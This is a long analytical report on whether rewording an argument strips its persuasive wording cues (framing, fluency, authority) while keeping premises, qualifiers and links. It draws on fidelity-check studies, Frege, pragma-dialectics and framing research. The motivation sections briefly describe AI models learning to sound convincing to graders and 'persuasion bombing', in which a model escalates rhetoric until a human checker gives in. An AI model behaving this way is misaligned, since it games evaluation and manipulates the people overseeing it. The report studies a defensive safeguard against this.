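# Whether rewording an argument removes its persuasive force without distorting its content

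## The question and how an answer is measured

Rewording an argument before anyone judges it is a proposed safeguard against persuasion by style. People rate arguments partly by how the text describes the facts, how smoothly it reads and how much authority its writer claims. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can also judge an argument differently when only its wording changes. Under the safeguard, a second party restates the argument in other words, and the judge reads only the restatement. This is worth doing only if the restatement removes the persuasive effect of the original wording without changing the argument.

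An invented example shows the intended result. A newspaper column runs:

> Any serious economist will tell you that the city is bleeding money on its night buses. After midnight, three seats in four go empty. A trial in one district found that vans on call would probably carry the same passengers for less. Empty seats, empty purse! So the council should replace the night buses with vans.

A careful rewording might be:

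> The city's night buses lose money. Three quarters of their seats are unoccupied after midnight. According to a trial in one district, on-call vans would probably carry the same passengers at a lower cost. The council should therefore replace the night buses with vans.

The rewording removes "serious economist", which was an *authority cue*, a sign of expertise or endorsement such as a title, a citation or a confident tone. It also removes "bleeding", which was *framing*, the presentation of the same facts under one description or emphasis rather than another. The slogan about the purse worked through *fluency*, the ease with which a reader takes in a text. All three are *wording cues*, features of expression that move the reader.

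A rewording should preserve the argument's *content*, which includes the premises, the conclusion, the evidence, the inferential links between them and the *qualifiers*. Qualifiers are words that limit a claim's scope, strength or certainty, such as "after midnight", "in one district" and "probably". The careful version keeps all three. *Semantic drift* is a change in content, whether it happens in one rewrite or gradually over several.

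The *rewriter* restates the text and the *evaluator* judges it; either can be a person or a language model. *Persuasive force* is how far a text moves the evaluator towards its conclusion, whether by good reasons or by other means. *Rewording* aims to keep everything the text claims. A summary has to leave things out to be shorter, so evidence about summaries does not automatically apply to rewording.

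The example makes the sorting look cleaner than it is. If the columnist had asked a dozen economists, the opening phrase would be a clumsy report of evidence, and deleting it would weaken the case unfairly. "Bleeding" might mean that the losses are large. Two descriptions that are true of exactly the same facts can still carry different information, because a listener may learn something from which one the speaker chose.

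### Where the proposal comes from

Rewording of this kind is partly ordinary classroom practice. The textbook chapter *Streamlining* tells students what to remove from an argument before evaluating it: repetition, wordiness, slanted language, concessions to the other side, and phrases such as "it is clear that", which only express the arguer's attitude. Its main example of slant is a Forbes article by Janet Novack against self-esteem lessons in elementary schools. Novack called the lessons fads and their supporters "do-gooders" with a "touchy-feely" subject. Those words carry some information, but far too little to establish that the lessons don't belong in schools, and they persuade mostly through negative feeling. The chapter acknowledges that a neutral substitute may not exist. "Those with a concern for society" is milder than "do-gooders", but it is slanted in the supporters' favor.

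Two of the chapter's rules would do damage if a rewriter followed them for an evaluator, who, unlike a student streamlining an argument, doesn't have the original to check. The first rule is to drop attitude phrases, including "perhaps" and "probably". Applied to the argument about night buses, it would turn the tentative finding about the vans into a definite one. The second is to cut concessions, as when someone recommending a book admits that the reviews were mostly bad. The chapter is right that a concession doesn't support the conclusion, but cutting this one would keep the evaluator from learning about the bad reviews.

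The newer motive is a worry about training AI to do philosophy, where there is usually no answer key to train against. The obvious approach is to have professional philosophers grade a model's arguments and to train it towards high grades. This rewards whatever the graders find convincing, so the model could improve its grades by reasoning better or by learning how good reasoning sounds, and the developer could not tell which from the grades alone. *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* (2026) goes further, predicting that AI will far exceed human powers of persuasion within our lifetimes. If a system can make either side of a question convincing, being convinced is weak evidence that its argument is right.

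Not everyone expects graders to fail in this way. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest post for the research organisation Forethought, Bentham's Bulldog proposes that philosophers grade AIs for competence, that the improved AIs grade the next generation, and so on. Graders would assess the quality of the reasoning, not whether they agree with the answer. The plan depends on good philosophy being easier to recognise than to produce. That is plausible when philosophers read Derek Parfit, whose writing was not optimised for their approval. It is less obviously true when an optimiser has fitted a text to the grader's taste, which is the case where rewording would need to help.

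Writers on highly persuasive AI have suggested having a weaker model rephrase a stronger model's output before people read it. MIT Sloan, reporting on work co-written by the Harvard visiting researcher Steven Randazzo, describes "persuasion bombing", in which a model answers a human checker's doubts with escalating rhetoric until the checker gives in. One recommended defence, a cruder version of rephrasing that is already available to businesses, is to prompt the model for neutral, academic responses. This relies on the persuading model to tone down its own output, whereas the proposal examined here gives that job to a different model.

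### From author to evaluator

The full procedure has four steps.

1. An author, human or machine, writes an argument.
2. A rewriter restates it, under an instruction to keep the content and drop the wording cues.
3. A fidelity check compares the two texts. If the content has changed, the text goes back for repair.
4. An evaluator reads only the reworded text and gives a verdict.

The evaluator must not see the original argument, because seeing it would defeat the purpose of rewording it. The checker has to compare both versions to decide whether they make the same argument, and is therefore exposed to every cue the rewording is meant to remove. This is probably tolerable, because the checker's question is narrower and can be answered without judging whether the argument is good.

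The rewriter is the more worrying part of the procedure. Language models write fluently, so rewriting a clumsy text may make it more fluent and replace the old cue with a new one. Using a weaker model creates a different problem, because it may misunderstand a subtle argument. The procedure would then most distort the arguments that most need a fair reading.

### Three measures

*Retained force* is the share of the original's persuasive effect that the reworded text still has. To estimate it, an experimenter assigns readers at random to the original, the reworded text or an irrelevant control text, and asks them before and after reading how far they agree with the conclusion on a 100-point scale. Then

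$$\text{retained force} = \frac{\text{reworded shift} - \text{control shift}}{\text{original shift} - \text{control shift}}$$

In an invented example, the original moves readers by 10 points, the reworded text by 6 and the control by 1. Retained force is (6 − 1)/(10 − 1) = 5/9, or about 0.56. Subtracting the control's 1 point removes the change that neither text caused, since people's answers vary when they are asked the same question twice.

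The ratio can exceed 1. Horizons' *to reformulate is to improve persuasion* (2023), a magazine report on experiments by Younis and colleagues, says that when speakers restate their own point in other words, listeners find the restatement persuasive, and it can lend the speaker "the aura of an expert". The comparison is loose, because those speakers added a restatement to what they had already said, whereas a rewriter replaces the text. But the finding is still a reason not to assume that rewording can only reduce persuasion. The ratio is also unreliable when the original hardly persuades anyone. If the original moves readers by 2 points and the control by 1, an error of a single point in the reworded shift changes the ratio by 1.

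When retained force is 5/9, the missing 4/9 may have come from slogans and borrowed authority, or from a premise that the rewriter dropped. To distinguish these cases, someone measures *content change* by listing the premises, qualifiers, links and so on in the original, then counting how many the new text keeps, loses or alters, and how many new ones it adds.

A careless rewording of the column might read: "The city's night buses lose money, and three quarters of their seats are unoccupied. A trial found that vans on call, which pollute less, carry the same passengers at half the cost. The council should therefore replace the night buses with vans." The original has one conclusion, three premises (the loss, the empty seats, the cheaper vans), three qualifiers and two links (from the trial to the claim about vans, and from the premises to the conclusion). The careless version keeps five of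 these nine items, changes one ("for less" becomes "at half the cost") and drops all three qualifiers. It also adds a premise about pollution. It reads just as neutrally as the careful version, and an evaluator who saw only this version would have no reason to suspect it.

*Streamlining* cites an old poll in which 48% of respondents favoured withdrawing US Marines from Lebanon and 47% opposed it, yet 55% agreed, and 39% disagreed, that Lebanon needed American help, including the Marines, after a long occupation by foreign forces. The chapter treats the two statements as substantially the same claim in different words. But the second statement includes a reason, the occupation, that the first lacks, so some of those who changed sides may have been responding to that reason rather than to the wording.

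Counting items gives each one the same weight, although losing "probably" can matter far more than losing "after midnight". Two people may also divide the same text into different items.

Suppose now that the content survives and the force drops. That is still not a success, because the evaluator may simply have become harder to convince of anything. *Discrimination* is the gap between how often an evaluator accepts sound arguments and how often unsound ones. These numbers are invented as well:

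| | Sound arguments accepted | Unsound arguments accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| Rewording A | 70% | 40% | 30 points |
| Rewording B | 60% | 40% | 20 points |

Rewording A improves judgement because it lowers acceptance of sound arguments by 10 points and of unsound arguments by 20. Rewording B lowers both by 20 points, so it reduces persuasion without improving judgement. Someone who looked only at the accepted arguments could miss this. With equal numbers of sound and unsound arguments, the sound share of those accepted rises from 57% under the original wording to 60% under B, and a general reluctance to accept arguments is enough to produce that small rise. The gap between the acceptance rates for sound and unsound arguments is a more reliable measure, though it is zero for an evaluator who accepts everything or nothing, whatever the arguments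 are like.

Discrimination is the main test of whether rewording helps. It is also the hardest measure to obtain, because the experimenter must know beforehand which arguments are sound, and in philosophy this is mostly unknown.

### What a fidelity check can detect

Counting premises by hand is slow, so researchers use automatic scores. Embedding similarity takes the least effort. A language model turns each text into a long list of numbers, called its embedding, so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. A score near 1 means the two lists are almost alike. *ECHO* (2026), a study of whether an attacker can link anonymous peer reviews to submissions, reports a result that seems to support the proposal. After a model paraphrased the reviews into neutral academic English, their similarity in style was 0.59, compared with 0.92 after a light edit for grammar and clarity. Embedding similarity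 stayed above 0.99.

That 0.99 is worth much less than it seems. Baral (2026), in *LexFlip*, took sentences from two Quebec statutes and made 373 small edits that change the law, for example by replacing *doit* (must) with *peut* (may). For each scoring method, Baral then asked how much of the method's working range such an edit uses up:

$$\text{margin} = \frac{m(s,s) - m(s,s')}{m(s,s) - m(s,u)}$$

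Here *m* is the score for a pair of sentences, *s* the original, *s′* the edited sentence and *u* an unrelated one. A method gets 1 if it scores the edited sentence as low as the unrelated one, and 0 if it scores it as high as the original. Seven embedding-based methods got between 0.022 and 0.039. One of them, a version of BERTScore, which matches texts word by word through their embeddings, gave 1.000 to the identical sentence, 0.982 to the one with its legal force changed and 0.193 to the unrelated one. Baral did not test the model that produced the 0.99 in *ECHO*, but since all seven methods scored so low, that figure is decent evidence that the reviews kept their topic and almost no evidence that they kept their qualifiers.

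A high score can also mean that the rewriter barely changed the text. *perturber* (2026), which describes a service for generating same-meaning variants of texts, therefore pairs a language model's judgment of whether the meaning stayed the same with edit distance, which measures how much the wording changed. Embedding similarity was not useful as the second measure because it rose and fell with the model's judgment. The model also had to recognize when meaning had changed. It judged the meaning to be the same in 15% of cases where the change was supposed to alter content, compared with 67% where it was supposed to preserve it.

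**Two-way entailment** is closer to what the question requires. One text entails another if whoever accepts the first must accept the second. *Improving Paraphrase Detection with the Adversarial Paraphrasing Task* (2021) defines two sentences as paraphrases if and only if each entails the other, and language models trained on the task can estimate whether entailment holds in each direction. The rewriter has added something if the original does not entail the new text, and has left something out if the new text does not entail the original. Dropping "probably" counts as an addition, because the unhedged claim "vans carry the same passengers" goes beyond what the trial supported.

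On the statutes this method had a margin of 0.670, far ahead of the rest. Baral cautions that the models may be recognising a familiar type of sentence pair, because the edits are mostly negations, modal verbs and quantifiers, which are also the main material in entailment models' training data. A more fundamental limit for studying arguments is that two texts can entail each other's facts even when their reasoning runs in opposite directions. "The buses are empty, therefore they lose money" and "the buses lose money, therefore they are empty" assert the same two facts, but with the premise and conclusion swapped.

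Human ratings catch some things that entailment does not. In *Short-form Text Rewriting with Phi Silica* (2026), people rating rewrites accepted reordered sentences and substituted words but marked down subtle shifts in fact, changes in implied intent and inferences that the source did not support. But people are also more lenient than a test of two-way entailment. In the corpus of *Paraphrasing, textual entailment, and semantic similarity above word level* (2022), only 64% of the pairs that annotators called paraphrases entailed each other in both directions. Another 28% did so in one direction only, and 8% in neither. In one pair from the 8%, one sentence was about getting something and the other about a higher *chance* of getting it. That is close enough for most purposes, but dropping "chance" from an argument would remove a qualifier.

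Raters also disagree a great deal. Baral reanalysed the scores that five law students gave to 297 simplified insurance clauses for how well each kept its legal meaning. Three of the students gave average scores of 7.61 out of 10, and the other two gave 4.34. The difference in length between a clause and its simplification correlated with the average rating at 0.64, more strongly than any embedding or entailment score did. This is probably because the students deducted points for omissions, which make texts shorter.

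A language model prompted with the students' scale did better still on that comparison, at 0.755. But it gave an average score of 6.69 out of 10 to clauses whose legal force had changed. This was largely because the scale deducts one point per error, however serious, and a simpler instruction raised the model's margin from 0.421 to 0.687. Anyone who uses a model to check fidelity should therefore first test the prompt on deliberately distorted rewordings.

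Certainty needs a separate check. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats "X may cause Y" and "X causes Y" as alike in meaning but different in expressed certainty; this report counts that difference as one of content. The paper found that older classifiers, which score each text separately, gave uniformly high scores and missed the shifts in certainty. It replaces them with a model that reads both texts, without being told which is the original, and picks the one that expresses the main finding with greater certainty. The model compares each pair twice, in opposite orders, and contradictory answers count as a tie. Its answers correlated with the consensus of 129 human raters at 0.47, against 0.34 for the average individual. Outdoing the average rater is a low bar, though, because agreement among the raters was only about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

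None of these scores represents how an argument's claims support or attack each other. That requires a graph, with claims as points and arrows for "supports" and "attacks". Cunningham, Greene and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation*, built such graphs for European Parliament debates and for summaries of them by two models, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku. Summaries, unlike rewordings, inevitably lose some content, but the method would work on either.

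The provisions under debate are at the root of each graph. Each provision starts with a score of 0.5, and each argument from a speech starts at 0.2. A standard rule called DF-QuAD then adjusts each provision's score to account for the arguments for and against it. In an invented example, two arguments support a provision and one attacks it. The supporting arguments combine to 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36, and the attacking argument counts 0.2. The difference, 0.16, moves the provision 16% of the way from 0.5 to 1, which gives 0.58. If the summary leaves out the attacking argument, the result is 0.68, so a summary can make a provision look better supported than it was even when every sentence in it is true.

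Cunningham and colleagues compare source and summary on five properties:

- the share of speech arguments that bear on some provision
- the ratio of arguments for and against each provision
- whether each provision keeps its status as acceptable or not under a stricter, all-or-nothing rule
- whether provisions with net support or net opposition stay on the same side of 0.5
- whether each provision's strength stays within 0.1 of its original value

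The third was uninformative because no provision counted as acceptable to begin with. The last two showed that, in the two sampled debates, between 19% and 53% of provisions stayed on the same side, and between none and 52% kept their strength. Yet every summary had a BERTScore between 0.82 and 0.84. In the first debate, the worse summary, Haiku's, even got the higher entailment score, 0.69 to 0.60. That score measures how many of the summary's sentences the source supports, so a summary can score well by leaving out the opposition.

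One provision called for the EU's Better Regulation programme to continue. Its strength in the debate was 0.47, almost even but slightly against. In Sonnet's summary it was 0.54, with five supporting arguments and six attacks. In Haiku's summary it was 0.89, with three supporting arguments and one attack, which made a contested proposal look like a consensus.

Sonnet's summary also shows that the same-side test is too strict near 0.50. A move from 0.47 to 0.54 is small enough to pass the test of staying within 0.1, but it fails the same-side test because it crosses 0.50. Several provisions in that debate were at about 0.50, where almost any change would fail, and this partly explains the low same-side figures.

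The larger difficulty is drawing the graph. Cunningham and colleagues used Claude Haiku to classify whether one sentence in a pair supports the other, attacks it or does neither, and it was right on 68% of a test set. Expert annotators agreed with each other on 76.6% of pairs, so part of the error comes from the task itself. Since both graphs contain mistakes at that rate, some of the measured distortion may come from drawing the graphs rather than from the summary. The Better Regulation case is more convincing than the percentages because a reader can see from the listed arguments that the opposition is missing. For an argument of about a page, a person could draw both graphs by hand and compare them to get the tally of items kept, lost, altered and added, including the links.

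## What theory says about separating wording from content

Before counting how many items of an argument a rewrite keeps, someone has to decide which words count as content. Logicians and argumentation theorists offer principled ways to decide, and if these work, a rewriter can change or drop the other words without distorting the argument. Psychologists who study framing have found cases where those other words change people's choices, and they disagree about whether such wording should affect a choice.

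### Frege on thought and tone

The optimistic view, that rewording can leave content intact, owes most to Frege (1918). In *Der Gedanke* ("The Thought"), he uses *thought* for the part of a sentence's meaning that can be true or false. Sentences often also contain something the speaker does not assert, which may be meant to act on the hearer's feelings or imagination. Examples are the word "unfortunately" and the choice among *Pferd*, *Ross*, *Gaul* and *Mähre* (roughly "horse", "steed", "nag" and "jade"), which does not change the thought. Philosophers writing in English often call this extra part *tone*.

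Tone covers more than loaded words. Changing a sentence from active to passive does not change the thought it expresses, and neither does replacing "give" with "receive" and switching the giver and recipient. Frege thought that deeper work in logic would be impossible if such changes were not allowed. "But" differs from "and" only in suggesting that what follows contrasts with what one would have expected. Similarly, "Alfred has not come yet" suggests that someone expects Alfred, but it isn't false if nobody does.

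Sander (2019) explains in *Two misconstruals of Frege's theory of colouring* that, on this view, tone is not part of what a speaker asserts and affects neither whether the sentence is true nor what follows from it. A rewriter could therefore replace the premise "The cur howled all night" with "The dog howled all night" without changing the argument's logic. The philosopher David Kaplan, however, claimed that "Kaplan was promoted" follows from "That damn Kaplan was promoted" but not the other way round, which would mean that "damn" adds some content.

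Even on Frege's view, rewording can distort an argument. Some tone, such as rhyme, is purely aesthetic, but some communicates. A writer who says "she was poor but honest" conveys a belief that poverty and honesty contrast. In an argument, a "but" may also be the only sign of which premise is meant to answer which objection. An argument's content therefore includes more than the thoughts its sentences express.

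Replacing a loaded word with its neutral counterpart can also distort reports of what other people believe. Sander points out that someone can apparently believe that dogs are adorable without believing that curs are. Changing the word inside "my opponents believe that ..." may therefore attribute to the opponents a view they don't hold.

Replacing the word "I" can also change an argument's content. In one of Frege's examples, Dr Gustav Lauben says "I have been wounded", and Leo Peter later tells people that Dr Gustav Lauben has been wounded. A man who heard both but never learned the first speaker's name can't tell that they concern the same event. Frege concludes that in this case the two sentences express different thoughts. Rewriters often change "I" to "the author", usually without harm. But that change would turn Descartes's "I think, therefore I am" into "the author thinks, therefore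 the author exists", which readers can no longer test on themselves.

Frege expected the least tone in mathematics, physics and chemistry, and more in history and the humanities, which he placed nearer to poetry. He admitted that even a writer who sees the danger sometimes finds tone hard to avoid. This is a difficulty for a proposal aimed mainly at philosophy, which is one of the humanities.

### Reconstructing an argument in four operations

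Frege was concerned with single sentences. Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst, who founded the school of argumentation theory known as pragma-dialectics, were concerned with whole arguments. They treat an argumentative text as an attempt to resolve a difference of opinion. The analyst keeps whatever bears on resolving it, leaves out the rest, and gets from the text to the reconstruction by four operations:

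- *deletion* removes digressions, repetition and anything else that has no bearing on the dispute
- *addition* makes explicit what the text leaves unsaid, such as a missing premise
- *substitution* replaces vague or indirect wording with a plain statement
- *permutation* puts the parts in an order that shows what supports what

Here is an invented passage to try them on:

> Close the reading room on Sundays? It makes my blood boil. I have worked at that desk for twenty years, and half the people who come on a Sunday are students with nowhere else to study. Who would lock them out?

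And a reconstruction:

> The library should keep the reading room open on Sundays. Someone who has worked at its desk for twenty years reports that half the Sunday visitors are students with nowhere else to study. A library should not close a room to people who have nowhere else to study.

Deletion removed the mention of boiling blood. Substitution turned the rhetorical questions into statements, and permutation put the conclusion first. Addition supplied the general principle in the last sentence, which the writer relied on but never stated.

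Addition is risky because the rewriter may have to choose a principle for the writer. The principle above is easy to attack, since no library can stay open all night for everyone with nowhere to go. A weaker version, "The needs of such students are a good reason to keep a room open", is harder to attack but gives the conclusion less support. The writer chose neither, yet the evaluator would hold the writer to whichever one the rewriter picked. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst themselves accept a reading that the text doesn't support only in exceptional cases, when no other charitable reading is left. An analyst who publishes a reconstruction beside the original can defend that choice, but a rewriter can't if the evaluator never sees the original, so rewording should avoid addition as far as possible.

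Deletion also needs judgement. *Streamlining* recommends cutting concessions, but warns that a clause beginning with "however" may be a premise. In its example, the argument is that we are either mortal or immortal, and we won't live forever, so we are mortal. The conclusion doesn't follow without the claim that we won't live forever.

The four operations also don't determine whether to keep the writer's mention of twenty years at the desk. It could be a boast, or it could be the writer's only evidence about who comes on Sundays. The reconstruction above keeps it, but an analyst who read it as a boast would have deleted it under the same rules.

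### The disease problem

On both of these theories, a sensible judge can ignore wording that leaves the facts alone. The best-known evidence that people don't ignore it is an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, published in 1981. They asked people to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600, and to choose between two programmes. One had a certain outcome and the other was a gamble. Half the participants read about people saved and the other half about people dying:

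| Wording | Certain outcome | Chose it | Gamble | Chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 saved | 72% | 1/3 chance that 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that nobody is | 28% |
| Deaths | 400 die | 22% | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that 600 die | 78% |

If 200 of the 600 survive, 400 die, so the rows describe the same two programmes, each of which saves 200 people on average. Changing the wording still raised the share of participants who chose the gamble over the certain option by 50 percentage points. According to *Streamlining*, which retells the problem with a general and 600 soldiers, people often keep recommending opposite actions even after noticing that the two versions match. Professional philosophers also show framing effects, despite their expertise.

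Tversky and Kahneman took the result as a breach of *description invariance*, the principle that equivalent descriptions should lead to identical decisions. If they are right, the influence of the wording is an error. Replacing "200 will be saved" with "400 will die" would only introduce the opposite error, because the two phrases push readers toward different choices. The obvious fix is to give both numbers. That also makes clear what happens to the other 400 people, which "200 people will be saved" leaves unstated.

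### What a reader can learn from the choice of frame

Sher and McKenzie, in *Framing Effects and Rationality*, reject description invariance in its usual form. They accept that two logically equivalent statements support exactly the same inferences, but a listener also knows that a particular speaker chose the wording. "The speaker said A" is not equivalent to "the speaker said B", even when A and B are equivalent. Speakers choose their words for reasons, and a listener may be able to infer something about those reasons.

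In *Information leakage from logically equivalent frames*, Sher and McKenzie (2006) hold that *information equivalence* is what matters for rational choice. They define two frames as information equivalent when a listener can infer nothing relevant to the choice from which frame the speaker picked. When the listener can infer something relevant, they say that the frame "leaks" information.

The proof takes one step of probability theory. Let *C* be some background fact that matters to the listener, and suppose that speakers are more likely to use frame *A* when *C* is true. By Bayes' rule,

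$$P(C \mid \text{says } A) = \frac{P(\text{says } A \mid C)\,P(C)}{P(\text{says } A \mid C)\,P(C) + P(\text{says } A \mid \text{not } C)\,P(\text{not } C)}$$

People rate ground beef more highly when the label reads "75% lean" than when it reads "25% fat". In an invented example, a shopper starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the beef is leaner than usual. An honest butcher says "75% lean" 80% of the time when the beef is leaner than usual and 40% of the time when it isn't, and otherwise says "25% fat". A shopper who hears "75% lean" should now put the chance of leaner-than-usual beef at 0.4/(0.4 + 0.2), or 67%. A shopper who hears "25% fat" should put it at 0.1/(0.1 + 0.3), or 25%. Both learn the same fact about the beef, but they are right to value it differently because the butcher's choice of words is evidence of whether it is leaner than usual.

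This is consistent with Frege's view, because the thought is the same in both cases and the extra information comes from the speaker's choice to express it one way. That choice of frame is irrelevant to whether the conclusion follows from the premises, so a rewriter can neutralise it for an evaluator who is judging only that. But the frame may be evidence about whether to believe the conclusion, and neutralising it removes that evidence. People who grade philosophical arguments are usually asked to judge some mixture of both.

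Fisher (2020) uses frames of this kind to test what is part of the meaning of words and what people infer from their use. If the meaning of "lean" turned out to include the comparison with a usual level, replacing it with "fat" would be semantic drift even by Frege's standards.

The reply is better supported for the beef example than for the disease example. Sher and McKenzie report strong evidence of leakage in *attribute framing*, where the wording describes a single proportion, such as the fat in beef or the survival rate of a treatment. They leave open whether leakage explains much about choices between a certain outcome and a gamble, as in the disease example. The 50-point shift in that example may therefore still be mostly a mistake.

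Even for beef, Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) give a rival explanation alongside the first, that "lean" simply has pleasanter associations than "fat". Leong (2017) describes a related account in which people who read "lean" think of the beef's good points first and so think of more of them. Showing that readers could have inferred something useful does not show that the inference persuaded them. McKenzie, Liersch and Sher are suitably modest in *Framing Effects, Default Effects, and Trust*, where they claim a rational, social explanation only "at least in part".

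### Can a framing effect be rational without new information?

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez makes the stronger claim that it can be rational to value one outcome differently under two descriptions, even when the decision-maker knows that they describe the same outcome. One of his examples is Agamemnon, who must sacrifice his daughter to the goddess Artemis before his fleet can sail for Troy. Agamemnon prefers following Artemis's will to failing his ships and people, but prefers failing them to murdering his daughter. Yet he knows that following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter are the same act. Bermúdez thinks these preferences are rational because each description brings out good reasons that the other leaves in the background.

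Critics have read the case in other ways. On one reading, these are preferences *other things being equal*. It is better to obey a goddess than to fail one's men, and better to fail one's men than to kill one's child, if nothing else is at stake. Since something else is at stake, the two preferences don't conflict until Agamemnon forms an overall view. Another reading is that he has only competing reasons and no overall preference yet, and that his shifting descriptions reflect his indecision. On either reading, someone who knew that both descriptions described the same act and had weighed all the reasons would have no excuse for choosing differently under each.

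The critics seem to have the stronger case in decision theory, but Bermúdez's example still shows a risk in rewording. "Agamemnon ends Iphigenia's life" is more neutral than "murders his daughter", but it omits the fact that she is his daughter, which the critics, too, would count as a reason. A careful rewording can drop "murders" if it says that he kills her and that she is his child. But if the argument is about whether the killing counts as murder, the rewording has to keep the word.

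### When the author is trying to persuade

The butcher's words were informative because he chose them partly according to the beef, whereas an author who picks frames to persuade does not choose them according to what they describe. The following reasoning is based on Sher and McKenzie's formula, not on an experimental finding.

Suppose a seller says "75% lean" whatever the usual level is. Both probabilities in the formula are then 1, and the shopper's estimate should stay at 50%. A shopper who mistakes the seller for the honest butcher raises the estimate to 67%, which is 17 points too high, even though the label is true. If the shopper thinks the speaker is equally likely to be the seller or the honest butcher, the right estimate is 56%. An evaluator who is unsure about the author can therefore learn a little from the favourable frame, but one who trusts the author too much would be better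 off without it.

An unfavourable frame, one that goes against the author's interest, is worth keeping even when the author's honesty is in doubt. The seller never says "25% fat", so anyone who does must be the honest butcher, and the estimate should fall to 25% just as before. A rewriter who neutralises every frame by the same rule would discard this information along with the sales talk.

Some evidence suggests that people can make this adjustment. In an experiment that Leong (2018) presented on a conference poster, speakers in a competitive condition stopped choosing frames according to the usual level, and listeners stopped drawing different inferences from them. This is more encouraging for evaluators who know they are in a contest than for someone reading a polished essay by an author whose aims aren't obvious. If pleasant associations partly explain why frames persuade, a reader could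 also stop drawing the inference and still prefer the beef described as lean.

A language model trained to win graders' approval is closer to the seller than to the butcher, and putting its arguments in neutral frames probably loses little. The loss may be considerable for a sincere human author's arguments.

The rewriter's choice of frame can also mislead. If the reworded text reads "25% fat", an evaluator may infer that the beef is fattier than usual. That inference would be right if an honest butcher had chosen the wording, but the rewriter knows nothing about usual fat levels. Giving both the fat and lean percentages avoids this. The rewriter could instead state the original hint outright ("this beef is leaner than usual"), but then the author appears to assert something they only suggested. If the hint is false, the rewording has added a false premise to an argument that was misleading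 but true.

### Authority and confidence

Authority cues raise the same difficulty in a more practical way. In *Systemic Means of Persuasion and Argument Evaluation*, Będkowski and Rogowska (2024) build on the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong's observation that every premise can prompt a demand for a reason, and every reason a demand for another, so arguers need ways to stop. They can assure the audience that reasons exist without giving them ("doctors agree"), guard the claim by weakening it ("it is likely that"), discount an objection by mentioning it first, or use evaluative language ("a good person"). Będkowski and Rogowska stress that speakers can use all of these honestly or to manipulate.

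"Smoking causes cancer because doctors agree that it does" is clearly an argument from expert opinion. "Doctors agree that smoking causes cancer" might be the same argument, or just an assurance that makes the claim easier to accept. A rewriter who treats it as an assurance and shortens the sentence to "smoking causes cancer" also removes the only reason the text gave for the claim.

Citations, too, both make a text look scholarly and indicate that somebody has looked into the matter and where to check. A citation's value as a reason depends on whether the source exists and supports the claim, which neither the author's tone nor the rewriter's can establish. Anyone can insert an invented citation to make an argument look better supported. A sensible compromise is to change "as the eminent Professor Hale has conclusively shown" to "Hale reports" and have the fidelity checker, or someone else,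 look up the source. If Hale's eminence is real and relevant, this rewording removes useful information.

The same expression of confidence can weaken or strengthen a claim depending on how it is used, so these expressions can't be classified from a list. Będkowski and Rogowska note that the Polish word for "I think" often weakens a claim in parliamentary speeches and strengthens it in competitive debates. *Streamlining* makes a similar point about "I believe that", which is a hedge or an assurance depending on which word the speaker stresses.

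Words that honestly express confidence are also useful to a reader. If a writer's "certainly" claims are true 90% of the time and an equal number of "probably" claims are true 60% of the time, a reader who sees the claims without those words can only estimate a 75% chance that each is true. But if a writer says "certainly" throughout for effect, removing it loses nothing. As with frames, the rewriter would have to know which kind of author wrote the text to tell whether removing the words loses information, and usually doesn't.

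### Sorting the features

The table sorts the features discussed so far by what an evaluator loses if they disappear.

| Feature | Example | Kind | Treatment in a rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhyme, slogan, exclamation | "Empty seats, empty purse!" | Ornament | Delete |
| Outburst of feeling | "It makes my blood boil" | Ornament, unless the feeling is itself a premise | Delete |
| Loaded noun | "cur" | Ornament in a plain claim; content in a report of someone's belief | Neutral word in the first case, original in the second |
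| Choice between equivalent frames | "75% lean" | Cue with evidential value if the author is sincere | Give both figures |
| Claim to consensus, citation | "Doctors agree" | Cue with evidential value | Keep the source, drop the praise |
| Assurance | "certainly" | Cue with evidential value if the author uses it selectively | Keep if other claims in the text are weaker |
| Basis of a first-hand report | "twenty years at that desk" | Content | Keep |
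| Qualifier | "probably", "in one district" | Content | Keep |
| Inferential link | "therefore", "but" before a reply to an objection | Content | Keep |

The optimistic and sceptical cases lead to different predictions. If wording and content separate cleanly, evaluators should reach the same verdict on two careful rewordings of one argument, and changing a reason should affect their verdict more than changing the words. Rewording should also help them tell sound arguments from unsound ones, if unsound arguments get more of their persuasive force from ornament than sound ones do.

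If wording is partly evidence, rewording should make readers less likely to accept sound arguments too. Readers should get better at telling sound arguments from unsound ones mainly for texts whose authors optimised them to persuade, and could get worse at it for texts by sincere authors. A drop in persuasive force after rewording would be consistent with either result.

Two further experiments would be more informative. One is to put the information from the deleted cue back into the text in plain words, where it is true, for instance "this beef is leaner than most". If the cue persuaded readers because they inferred this information from it, much of the lost force should return. If it persuaded them through a pleasant association with the word "lean", a different phrase would not restore that force as easily. The other experiment is to keep the wording unchanged and tell half the readers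 that the author is paid to persuade them. This should largely stop the frame from influencing readers who were drawing inferences from it, but make little difference to those who were moved by associations.

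## Experiments in which people read reworded arguments

Giving people different versions of an argument directly tests how much of its force depends on its wording. Researchers have done this with emotional language and with opinions that a language model wrote up for the people who held them. The experiments on ease of reading, claims to expertise and jargon added or varied these features, so they give only indirect evidence of what happens when a rewriter removes them.

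### Taking the emotion out

The experiment closest to the proposal is by Chen and Eger (2025), in *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?* They collected 250 pairs of arguments, 50 from each of five sources:

- UK parliamentary debates on bills about animals and family leave
- UK parliamentary debates on wars, refugees and migrants
- German parliamentary debates on the same subjects
- an English online debating site
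- a German collection of short arguments for statements such as "Sharks can get cancer"

Each pair contained two arguments for the same side of a question, one chosen as emotional and the other as plain. The language model GPT-4o then reworded the emotional argument to remove its emotional language and the plain one to add some.

Five people judged each pair and could call the two arguments equally convincing. They compared the two originals, each original with the other argument's rewording, and the two rewordings. Nobody compared an argument with its own rewording, because Chen and Eger didn't want people's opinions about whether emotion belongs in an argument to affect the verdicts.

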